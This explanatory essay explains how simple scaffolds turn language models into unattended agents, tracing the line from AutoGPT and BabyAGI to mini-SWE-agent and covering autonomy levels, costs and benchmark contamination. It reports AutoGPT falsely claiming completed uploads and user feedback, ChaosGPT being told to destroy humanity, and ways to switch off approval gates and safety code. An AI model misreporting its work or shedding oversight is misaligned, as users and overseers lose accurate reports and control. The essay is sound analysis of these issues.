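# How cheaply open-source scaffolds turn language models into unattended agents

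## What turns a language model into an unattended agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can describe how to repair a program or book a flight, but a person has to do it. In 2023, programmers began to publish open-source software (code that anyone may read, change and run) that carries out the actions a model chooses. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were among the first. By 2026, such programs included agents that write and test code, agents that click through websites, and assistants that stay on all day and start work when a message arrives.

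Some of these agents run without anyone approving their actions, and some researchers want to ban fully autonomous ones. Whether a ban would restrict anything scarce depends on which part of an agent is hard to make, so it helps to look at how one is built from scratch.

### One part at a time

A developer wants a failing automated test in a code project to pass. She pastes the error message and the relevant file into a bare model, and the model returns text, perhaps a correct fix. She copies the fix into the file, runs the test again, gets a second error and pastes that in too. Most of her effort goes into copying text between the model and the computer, which a program can do for her.

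The *scaffold* is the program around a language model that runs the loop, offers the tools and manages the text the model receives. Many developers call it a harness. In *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) give the equation agent = model + harness. They treat "scaffold" as a near-synonym of "harness" and distinguish both from a "framework", a code library such as LangChain that developers import to build an agent.

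A scaffold needs at least one *tool*, which is any action it lets the model take, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking in a browser. Along with the prompt, the scaffold sends the model a short description of each tool, giving its name, what it does and the inputs it accepts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) includes the description of the command-line tool in Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. That tool's inputs include a command, a working directory and a time limit. To use it, the model outputs structured text requesting a command, such as one that runs the failing test, and the scaffold executes the command.

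A single tool call would produce only the error message, so the scaffold adds the result to the text it sent before and calls the model again. This cycle of proposed action, execution and new input is the *agent loop*. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes nearly the same job. On the first pass, the model requests a test run and the scaffold returns three failures. On the second, the model requests the source file and the test file. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a plain sentence, and the loop ends.

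The loop follows a simple *stopping rule*, continuing while the model's output contains a tool request and stopping when it doesn't. Codex uses the same rule. Because the rule only detects the absence of further requests, a model that outputs "all tests pass" after a botched edit ends the loop just as one that fixed the bug does. Developers therefore set outer limits. Claude Code accepts a cap on passes or spending, and Anthropic points out that a cap of two passes would have stopped its example before the edit. Developers can also check the result when the agent is about to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a setting in which a second model tests a stated condition at that point and restarts the work until the condition holds or the permitted tries run out. That condition is easy to write for a failing test, but not for a open-ended task like "improve this codebase".

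The agent also needs a *record of past steps*, because the model works only from the text in the current call. With each call, Codex resends the instructions, the tool descriptions, the original request, and every tool call and result so far. The record grows with each pass until it approaches the limit of the *context window*, the amount of text, including its own output, that a model can take into account in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request and use up the window. Codex and Claude Code both use compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version. Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation. This doesn't matter for a repair that takes four passes, but in a job that runs all day, the record could lose an instruction such as "leave the payment code alone".

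The scaffold described so far executes every request at once, but it can instead wait for a person to allow an action. This pause is called an *approval gate*. In Claude Code, a developer can configure the gate to let certain tools run without a prompt, let through only commands that begin in a certain way, accept all file edits, or bypass the permission prompts. Anthropic advises using the bypass only in containers and other isolated environments. A refusal doesn't end the run, since the scaffold returns it to the model as the tool's result and the model typically tries another approach. Software can also take the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, is the default on most subscription plans.

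The remaining part is the *trigger*, which starts a run. In everything above, the developer typed a request, but a clock, an incoming message or another program can also start a run. In one of Anthropic's one-line examples, the agent looks at a proposed code change every five minutes, addresses the reviewers' comments and repairs the failing checks. In another, it reads a feedback channel every hour and keeps going until every bug report it found has had a response. For the failing test, a script could start the agent when the nightly test run fails, and the developer would find a patch in the morning.

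An *unattended agent* takes many actions without a person approving them or watching as they happen. Often an automatic trigger starts the agent, but a person can also start it. For example, a developer who types a request, turns off the approval prompts and goes home has left an unattended agent running.

### Four properties that come apart

People use "autonomous" for at least four properties of these systems: running in a loop, acting without approval, starting without a request, and succeeding reliably. A system could have any one of these without the other three, but product announcements often mention them together, which makes it easy to take one as evidence of another.

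| Property | A system with only this property |
|---|---|
| Runs in a loop | A developer asks an agent to fix the test. The scaffold waits for her approval before every edit and command. The model is weak, and after thirty passes the test still fails. |
| Acts without approval | A developer runs a script that sends the error to a model once, overwrites the file with whatever comes back, and exits. The file is often worse afterwards. |
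| Starts without a request | A nightly job sends the error log to a model once and leaves a suggested fix, frequently wrong, for a developer to accept or discard. |
| Succeeds reliably | A developer asks a chatbot what a common error message means, gets a correct answer nearly every time, and does the rest herself. |

Commercial products combine these properties in different ways. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The command-line agents in the index run in a loop but require confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, waits for a request and then gives the user no way to take part until it finishes. Several business platforms let a customer set up an agent that starts when an email arrives or a database changes and runs without human involvement. Staufer and colleagues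 relied on public documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the index describes how developers have arranged control over their products but not whether the products work.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran shell commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their abilities or when they should defer to their owner. The paper places them at level 2 on Mirsky's 0-to-5 scale, because level 3 requires an agent to notice when it cannot handle a situation and hand control to a person. They would probably have rated higher on a scale that counted only how often a person had to step in.

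### Who sets the level of autonomy?

Grading machines by how much they leave to people is an old practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, but adopts a newer scale for AI agents, as the index does. That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's remaining role. The last column below applies these roles to the failing test.

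| Level | User's role | What the user does | The failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The developer hunts for the bug and asks the agent to suggest a line of code |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The developer rewrites the test while the agent edits the source file |
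| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take control directly | The agent plans the repair and asks which behaviour the developer intended |
| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles, supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions | The agent makes the repair and stops only for a database password |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, and can only shut the agent off | The developer learns of the repair from the log |

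Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. In their example, only the level changes. The model, which can operate a computer, stays the same, as do the tools, the machine and the user's request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user runs the searches while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports. At L5 the agent turns the same request into a finished report with its own data analysis. Feng and colleagues only sketched the five versions and didn't build or test them. The index offers some support from a real product, which ranges from L1 in ordinary chat to between L3 and L5 in its "deep research" mode. (Feng is an author of both works, so this is more another application of the idea than an independent check on it.) Claude Code's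 permission settings also support the claim, since a developer can change how often the scaffold asks for approval without changing the model.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs continuously in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has a browser and a shell but regularly asks its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. A rule based on autonomy in this sense would cover the calculator program but not the agent with the shell. The "user" in their definition can also be another AI system, so an L1 agent may have an attentive operator and still have no person in charge of it.

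*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework by staff of the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do. The first limits the second, so a system that can only give advice doesn't get authority to run a workflow. Under the framework, the organisation should also consider whether it can undo the agent's mistakes. It usually can when a coding agent commits a change to a repository that keeps earlier versions, but not when an agent sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

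This is sensible guidance on what a company should permit, but nothing in the scaffold enforces it. Anyone can switch off the approval gate and let a weak model run, though it will mostly fail. Autonomy is therefore a design choice in the sense that people can build an unattended agent even from a weak model. The claim is much weaker if it is about what people will find worth building, because few developers will leave an agent alone with work it usually gets wrong.

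The essay defines autonomy by whether anyone is in control, but its proposed test for autonomy depends on capability. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and rate it L5 if it reached a chosen success threshold. If it fell short, the evaluator would add user involvement round by round until it passed, and set the level by the help it needed. The weak model with its approval gate switched off is L5 by the definition, because its developer designed it to run without a user, but the test would rank it lower because it can't pass alone.

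The wider literature is split in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale whose top level is a system able to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and by that definition fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The index, which uses the five user roles, places some deployed browser and enterprise agents at L5. Both can be right about the facts, but a legal ban on fully autonomous agents would cover nothing that exists yet under the first definition and would cover products that businesses already use under the second.

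Turning a language model into an unattended agent takes little code. Barbaste and colleagues describe a working coding agent whose scaffold takes roughly 100 lines of Python, and they supply a 90-line scaffold for others to copy. One setting lets the agent act without approval, and one line starts it on a schedule. Whether the agent succeeds depends on the model and the task. Researchers often express success as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, have argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. But it is unclear what a ban on autonomy would restrict if running in a loop, acting without approval and starting without a request all take so little code, and only reliable success is hard to achieve.

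## What did AutoGPT and BabyAGI do in 2023, and why did they stall?

In spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, two open-source programs gave many people their first look at a language model running in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI's code on 2 April. Both used OpenAI's models rather than training their own. Their programs called the models over the internet, and the user paid OpenAI for each call.

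### BabyAGI's to-do list

Nakajima had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a start-up's co-founder and thought he could automate the whole exchange, as Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* He modelled the program on his own working day. In Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, he describes starting on the first item of his to-do list, adding items as the day goes on, and reordering the list at night. BabyAGI hands each of those jobs to a model. The user writes an objective and a first task, and the script then repeats five steps:

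1. The script takes the first task off the list.
2. It sends the objective and the task to the model, and treats the text that comes back as the result.
3. It stores the result in Pinecone, a database that finds stored passages by similarity of meaning, so that later calls can draw on it.
4. It sends the model the objective, the finished task, the result and the current list, and the model returns new tasks.
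5. It asks the model to put the list in order of priority, and starts again with whatever is now first.

Nakajima named the three model calls an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritisation agent, though all three are prompts to the same model. The published script had 105 lines of code, or 140 lines with comments and blank lines. According to *On AutoGPT* (Mowshowitz, 2023), Nakajima had GPT-4 write most of the code.

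BabyAGI had no stopping rule. It requested new tasks on every pass and ran until the user killed it or the account ran out of credit. It also had no tools. Kahn notes that the original version didn't carry out its own responses, so a task such as "book a venue" would have produced a paragraph about booking a venue, which the script then filed as the result. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a documentation page for a version built with the LangChain framework, shows that without tools the program writes a list of tasks and gets no concrete results from any of them. The original BabyAGI was barely an agent in this sense, since it could change only its own task list. Other developers soon added tools.

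### AutoGPT's commands and its continuous mode

AutoGPT could act from the start. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* counted about 7,300 lines of code in it, roughly fifty times as many as in BabyAGI. Much of the extra code let the model do things such as search the web, read and write files, run code, send tweets and start other agents.

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Dan Chen, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, read the code and described the loop in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*. On each pass, the program sent the model the goals, the list of commands and as much of the history as would fit. The model returned its reasoning and one command in a fixed format, and the program then waited for the user.

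*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one such step. An agent called VueGPT, which was meant to build websites with the software library Vue, proposed a Google search for Vue's latest version. The user could type "y" to allow the search, "y -N" to allow the next N commands, "n" to quit, or a sentence of feedback. Once the user agreed, AutoGPT ran the command and added the result to the history. It could also save the history in a database such as Pinecone, although Chen thought a plain text file worked just as well.

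AutoGPT's `--continuous` option lets the agent act without the user's approval. The documentation marks this "continuous mode" with a skull and advises against it, because it "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not usually authorise. A second option caps the number of passes. By default, the agent can't access files outside its workspace folder, but the user can turn that restriction off too.

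A few weeks after GPT-4 came out, AutoGPT already had a switch for unattended operation, called continuous mode, but few people could make good use of it. Latent Space described the mode as fully autonomous but so likely to go wrong that users had to monitor it closely, which meant the agent was not really unattended.

### What fifty steps cost

OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The cheapest version cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, and its context window held about 8,000 tokens. Suppose each step of an AutoGPT run sends 6,000 tokens and gets 500 back.

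- Input per step: 6,000 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.18
- Output per step: 500 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.03
- Fifty steps: 50 × $0.21 = $10.50

About 86% of that money pays for input, most of it text that the program has sent before. Xiao estimated that fifty steps, which he considered a common number for a small task, would cost $14.40, assuming that every step fills the window and a fifth of the tokens are output. Early steps cost less because there is little history to send. Xiao also pointed out that a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would pay the full amount again for a Thanksgiving one, because AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse.

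Ten dollars is cheap for finished work, but it is a lot to pay when the agent fails. An agent that got stuck overnight and took one step a minute for eight hours would take 480 steps and cost about $100 under the same assumptions. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these programs was accidentally running up large charges.

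### What users got for it

AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in seven days. By 21 April it had passed 100,000, more than the programming language Go, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. But a star is only a bookmark, and Mowshowitz noticed that few people were posting results. He found some reports that AutoGPT was useful for market research, but said it had otherwise accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he conceded that this was a little unfair to such a new program.

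Avram Piltch tested both programs for Tom's Hardware in April 2023. His best AutoGPT session took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for a web design company he had made up. The home page advertised a "team of experienced developers" that Piltch had never mentioned. He had told the agent that the company collects no user data, but the privacy policy listed data the company would collect.

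The agent also claimed to have done things it had no means of doing. While writing a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users, and Piltch typed yes. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though the text had barely changed. During the website job, it talked of uploading the pages to a server and then said the transfer had succeeded. It had no password for the server and, as far as Piltch knew, no command for uploading files. Such a claim does more damage in a loop than in a chat, because it enters the history and the model treats it as a record of something that happened when it is next called.

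BabyAGI was worse at keeping to a plan. Piltch asked it for five Windows tutorials. It listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the whole list and wrote the first tutorial on the new one. It kept doing this, sometimes repeating a topic from two steps earlier, until he stopped it by hand.

Other users had similar trouble. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, wanted market research on waterproof shoes, but his agent drifted to shoelaces. "They get confused," he told Fast Company, adding that agents couldn't tell when they were in a loop. Xiao cites users who left AutoGPT running all night and found it still looping in the morning. While planning a daughter's birthday party, Chen's agent tried to open a nonexistent file called "daughter_preferences.txt". Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* reports that some users got BabyAGI to simplify and test code, but only with a lot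 of guidance.

These anecdotes don't give a success rate, but they are consistent, and they come from people who wanted the programs to work as well as from sceptics. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an online discussion from the same weeks, reports surprise at how easily GPT-4 could be made to do multi-step planning and then, after a few days of using the two programs, surprise at how hard it was to get useful multi-step work out of them.

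### ChaosGPT

One user set up an AutoGPT agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. Fox News had covered it by 10 April. The agent reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets disparaging humankind. It achieved none of its five goals. Searching and tweeting were ordinary AutoGPT commands, and neither gave it access to weapons.

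Mowshowitz judged AutoGPT harmless for the time being, but he thought the episode answered people who ask why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity, because it showed that somebody will tell it to. The scaffold passes on whatever goals the user types, so it did nothing to prevent this, but the model sometimes refused such goals. Latent Space mentions that BabyAGI refused to turn the world into paperclips, a stock example in AI safety of a trivial goal pursued to disaster. The script had no rule against paperclips, so the refusal presumably came from GPT-4's training.

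He also argued that it was good for this to happen in 2023, because people were clearly going to turn models into agents, and it was better for them to start with weak models and meet the problems gradually than to start suddenly with a very capable one. A commenter on his post objected that his evidence for "clearly" was AutoGPT itself, and that hardly anyone had called for a ban on such programs. The objection seems right about the evidence, since AutoGPT showed that people build agents when nothing stops them, which is weak evidence about what they would do if there were a rule against it.

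### Was it the scaffold or the model?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a widely repeated explanation. As Latent Space quotes him, language models, unlike people, are unaware of their own strengths and limitations, including their finite context window, and an unlucky output can send them "off the rails". The window fills quickly, as the arithmetic above shows. If each step adds 500 tokens of the model's own output, twelve steps add 6,000 tokens, before counting the goals, the command descriptions and the results of the commands. In a fifty-step task, most of the early steps have dropped out of the prompt well before the end. The model then has no record of what it tried in those steps and may well propose it again.

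The databases were supposed to retrieve relevant passages, but Xiao thought they solved the wrong problem. A simple search through 10,000 stored entries takes less than a second, while each GPT-4 call took about ten seconds, so a faster lookup saved little time. He blamed the loops on the small set of commands and on GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts. Sequoia Capital added that the agents got little outside feedback, so a made-up step could go unchallenged.

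A mistake is the scaffold's fault if a competent person would also have made it, given only the text and commands that the model had.

BabyAGI's endless first tutorial looks like a scaffold failure on this test. When the script prompts the model for new tasks, it sends only the latest result and the current task list. If the model has written tutorial A and then tutorial B, A is no longer on the list and its result is no longer the latest, so nothing in the prompt shows that A is finished. A person given the same prompt might well put A back on the list. This fits what Piltch saw, assuming the version he ran still worked this way. Nakajima's own revision points to the same fault. The 300-line version described by E2B, a company that makes tools for agents, creates the task list once, works through it, and passes each task the earlier results it depends on. It also has a search tool.

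A person reading the list of commands AutoGPT gave the model, however, would have seen no way to upload a file and would not have reported the imaginary upload as a success. Nor would a person have made the errors with the focus group or the privacy policy, which contradicted instructions that were still part of the agent's goals. A better scaffold can catch some of these errors. Chen suggested checking a command's inputs before running it, which would have caught the missing birthday file. But such a check will catch a false privacy policy only if someone has anticipated that error.

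Many failures came from both the model and the scaffold. Chen describes agents that tried to open a tweet, got an "unauthorized" error and were stuck. A person would have guessed that they needed to log in, but the scaffold might not have given them a command for it. Looping also had both causes, since GPT-4 sometimes repeated itself even with its earlier attempts still in its context. Mowshowitz expected loops to be easy to fix and thought nobody had yet tried the obvious remedies for distraction. He predicted that use would soon show which things were hard for the model and which only needed the right scaffolding. Chen suggested several improvements to the scaffold, but the one thing he called a "must-have" was better models.

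In one small comparison at the time, the reviewer James Dolan changed only the model. He asked AutoGPT for the best laptops on the market and got a more comprehensive report with GPT-4 than with the older GPT-3.5. Stronger evidence came later. In 2026, Karpathy built "autoresearch", in which an agent repeatedly adjusts the code that trains a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects every leading AI laboratory to do the same at a larger scale and considers the remaining work "just engineering", though his agent had only 630 lines of training code to deal with. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, says coding agents "got really good" in November 2025. He also describes an autoresearch add-on that keeps its record in an ordinary file, much as Chen had recommended.

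Model improvement probably explains most of the difference, but these later agents don't isolate its effect, because they also have better tools than AutoGPT had and work on code, where a test or a training run shows whether a change helped. Piltch's home page had no such test. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024. According to the description of the *BabyAGI* package that replaced it, his efforts to expand the first version taught him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". The cleanest way to isolate the model's effect would be to run the original 105-line script from 2023 on a model from 2026. The individual tutorials would surely be better, but the program might still write the same one twice, because even a strong model can't take account of a result that the script doesn't send it.

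## How small can a working agent be today?

mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent from 2025, repairs real bugs with a core about as long as BabyAGI's 105-line script. A year earlier, the same team from Princeton and Stanford had released SWE-agent, which gave the model special tools for viewing and editing files. According to *Mini SWE Agent*, the project's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), models have since improved enough to do without most of those tools.

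### One tool, one list and two limits

The agent's only tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. Through the shell, the model can use any other program on the machine, such as `grep` to search files or `sed` to edit them. The scaffold keeps one list of messages and adds every command and every output to the end of it, without ever shortening it. A step limit and a spending limit stop a run that goes on too long. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, reproduces the main loop of the first version, and the whole cycle comes down to this:

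```
messages = [instructions, task]
loop:
    if steps >= step_limit or cost >= cost_limit:
        stop("limits exceeded")
    reply = call_model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    commands = find_shell_commands(reply)
    if there is not exactly one command:
        add an error message to messages
        continue
    output = run_in_new_shell(command, time_limit)
    if output begins with the finishing phrase:
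        stop("submitted")
    add output to messages
```

If a command exceeds its time limit, the scaffold adds an error message to the list and the loop continues. The scaffold also treats a reply without a command as an error, whereas Codex and Claude Code end the run. To finish, the model has to run a command that prints a fixed phrase. This makes an accidental stop less likely, but it doesn't check whether the repair works.

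The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, includes a bug that shows the loop at work. Django, a library for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Its pattern for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the position just before a final line break. The fix is to write `\Z`, which matches only the very end. If the model follows the workflow that the agent's standard prompt recommends, a run might go like this:

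| Call | Command in the model's reply | What the scaffold adds to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for "UsernameValidator" | The names of the files that mention it |
| 2 | Print the file that defines it | Two patterns, both ending in `$` |
| 3 | Write and run a script that checks "alice" plus a line break | "accepted" |
| 4 | Replace `$` with `\Z` in both patterns | A code for success and no other output |
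| 5 | Run the script again | "rejected" |
| 6 | Print the finishing phrase | Nothing, because the loop ends |

On the sixth call, the model receives twelve messages: the instructions, the task, its own five replies and the five outputs. Nothing in the loop is specific to fixing bugs. Gulati kept the bug-fixing prompt but asked the agent which starting number up to a million gives the longest Collatz sequence (repeatedly halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd). In four calls, the agent listed the folder, searched it for existing Collatz code, wrote and ran a script that found the answer (837,799), and printed the finishing phrase.

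The agent runs commands in this loop without human approval. Barbaste and colleagues list the step and cost limits as its only safety measures, though newer releases also limit running time and the number of consecutive malformed replies.

The 100 lines cover only the agent class, which contains the loop. An early version of the project's PyPI page, *mini-swe-agent*, lists another 100 lines for the connection to the model, the environment that runs commands and the start-up script. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines. Most of the difference is probably due to the user interface, a program for running benchmarks, a viewer for past runs and support for several kinds of container. The agent also relies on LiteLLM, a library that handles requests to different model providers, and on the shell, which other people have developed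 over decades. So someone has to write roughly 100 to 200 lines to get a working agent, but running it takes far more code.

### From 65% to 97% with the same small agent

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The issue counts as resolved if the project's tests, which the agent never sees, pass after its change. The developers reported the first two results below. The SWE-bench team produced the third in a run that Willison welcomed because the scores did not come from the model companies. The others come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard by a company that evaluates models.

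| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Date | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By September 2026 | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By September 2026 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By September 2026 | 97.0% |

The agent changed a little over this period. Since version 2, it has used the models' built-in format for tool requests instead of searching their text for a command. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. But the change of format is likely to affect scores much less than the choice of model does. On Vals AI's leaderboard, scores with mini-SWE-agent range from 7.8% for Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5.

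The first result best shows how much performance the small scaffold loses, because Anthropic had tested the same model in its own scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent's developers put Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 4 at 70%, while ForgeCode, a coding-tool vendor's blog, reports 72.7% at launch. The small agent was therefore 5 to 8 percentage points behind, or roughly 25 to 40 issues out of 500.

Anthropic did not publish that scaffold, so nobody outside the company can say where the extra points came from. The scaffold may not have been large. For an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic described one with a prompt, a shell tool and a file-editing tool. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* reports that a Claude Sonnet 4 agent did best with only two tools, after its developers removed their custom ones. So a good part of the gap may come from one extra tool and some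 tuning. Anthropic also had an incentive to choose a setup that suited its own model.

### Why the benchmark is a weak witness

OpenAI, which worked with the SWE-bench team to create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination (the problems had appeared in models' training data).

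To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention.

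To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some problems, including the username bug traced above. Gemini 3 Flash produced that bug's issue text and the change from `$` to `\Z` when given only its identification number. A model that produces the original fix in a benchmark run may be recalling it rather than working it out.

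Together, these findings make the latest scores look suspicious. About 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. OpenAI's reviewers considered them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, so an agent that solved every fair problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the faulty ones if Vals AI used the same tests. It could have guessed what some projects' maintainers wanted, but the more obvious explanation is that it had memorized solutions. The rise from 65% to about 80% more plausibly reflects improvement than the later rise to 97%, though contamination could have inflated the earlier scores too.

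Contamination also complicates the comparison between small and large scaffolds, because it may not raise every score equally. A model that has memorized which file to change, and how, depends less on good search tools or a careful record of its steps, so a minimal scaffold may score closer to a large one on the benchmark than it would on unfamiliar work.

The problems are also narrow. Willison counts 231 of the 500 from Django, and Vals AI's breakdown estimates that 455 would each take a person less than an hour. Only three would take more than four hours. A high score is evidence that the small agent can make short repairs to well-known Python projects, but little evidence that it can do a job that takes a day. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, marks it "Flawed"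 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Datacurve built a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, that avoids several of these problems. According to Epoch AI, programmers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. The tasks cover 91 projects in five languages. Hand-written checks test what the finished program does, so a solution can't fail merely because a function has an unexpected name. The agents work without internet access, and each one attempts the full set four times.

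Every entry on DeepSWE runs in mini-SWE-agent, so a good score there is better evidence than any SWE-bench Verified score that a small scaffold is enough for long tasks. The leaderboard includes no larger scaffolds, so it can't show how much one would add. The developers of mini-SWE-agent have also released ProgramBench, which they call "extremely challenging", and invite people to run the agent on it.

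### Ninety lines, and a million

The scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues offer for copying is slightly shorter than mini-SWE-agent's core but does more. Its four tools run shell commands, read files, write files and replace passages of text. The replacement tool returns an error unless the passage occurs exactly once. The scaffold loads standing instructions from files named AGENTS.md, cuts long outputs at 25,000 characters, and stops after 50 model calls or $5. Once the history reaches an estimated 120,000 tokens, the scaffold has the model write a summary and keeps only the opening instructions, the summary and the most recent 30% of the messages.

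Barbaste and colleagues did not test the agent. They conjecture "without proof" that with a leading model it would match mini-SWE-agent's scores. The code as printed would need some work first. It has only a placeholder for the connection to a model, and its tool descriptions omit the inputs, so the model would have to guess that the shell tool expects one named `cmd`. The user's task is the second message in the list, so the first compaction deletes it and the agent continues with whatever the summary preserved. A programmer could fix all this in a few dozen lines. The stronger evidence that an agent of this size can work is still mini-SWE-agent, which many people have run.

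Codex, by comparison, has about 1.12 million lines of code. Barbaste and colleagues think that most of the scaffolding in such products is overhead if the only aim is to score well on a benchmark. It does other work:

- **Safety.** Codex checks commands against written rules, can have a second model review them, and uses the operating system to confine what they can reach.
- **Recovery.** OpenHands, an open-source agent, looks for five patterns that suggest a run is stuck. OpenCode, another one, asks the user for permission after three identical tool calls.
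- **Cost control.** Claude Code holds back many tool descriptions until the model searches for them, which shortens the opening prompt by about 40%. It also orders the prompt so that the provider can reuse earlier processing.
- **Extensions.** Most of the large agents accept plugins, connections to outside services and packaged instructions for particular jobs.

Much of the rest goes into screens, editors and other ways for people to use the agent. A company needs these before it lets thousands of customers run an agent on their own files. But the safety code restricts what an agent can do, so a person who doesn't mind the risk can leave it out and still have an agent that repairs bugs.

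### What one run costs

Vals AI publishes the average model fee for each SWE-bench Verified task. With Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, an attempt costs $1.29 and takes nearly ten minutes. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores almost as well, it costs $0.10 and takes four. Suppose a developer schedules one such repair every night for a year:

- Claude Opus 5: 365 × $1.29 = about $471
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 365 × $0.10 = about $37

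At these success rates, counting failed attempts raises the cost of each resolved issue only slightly, to $1.33 and a little over $0.10. GPT-5.6 Luna is cheaper, resolving 93.0% of the issues at $0.04 each, and DeepSeek V4 Flash resolves 88.8% at $0.01. A year earlier, SWE-bench (2025) gave a command for repeating its run with GPT-5-mini for $18, or less than four cents a problem. Mistral Medium 3.5 costs far more, at $4.00 per task, but resolves only 66.4%.

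The fifty-step AutoGPT run of 2023 cost about $10.50, roughly eight times as much as a repair with Claude Opus 5 and a hundred times as much as one with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average attempt with Claude Opus 5 uses 1.09 million tokens, more than three times as many as the AutoGPT run, so the price per token has fallen even more than the price per run.

These averages come from short tasks. The cost of a run rises faster than its length because every call sends the whole list again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then *n* steps send 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. Fifty steps send about 1.3 million tokens and a hundred send about 5 million, so doubling the run roughly quadruples the total. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the cost still rises faster than the run's length. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens its list, a run that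 continues without reaching either of its limits will eventually fill the model's context window and fail.

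## Does a better scaffold still make an agent more capable?

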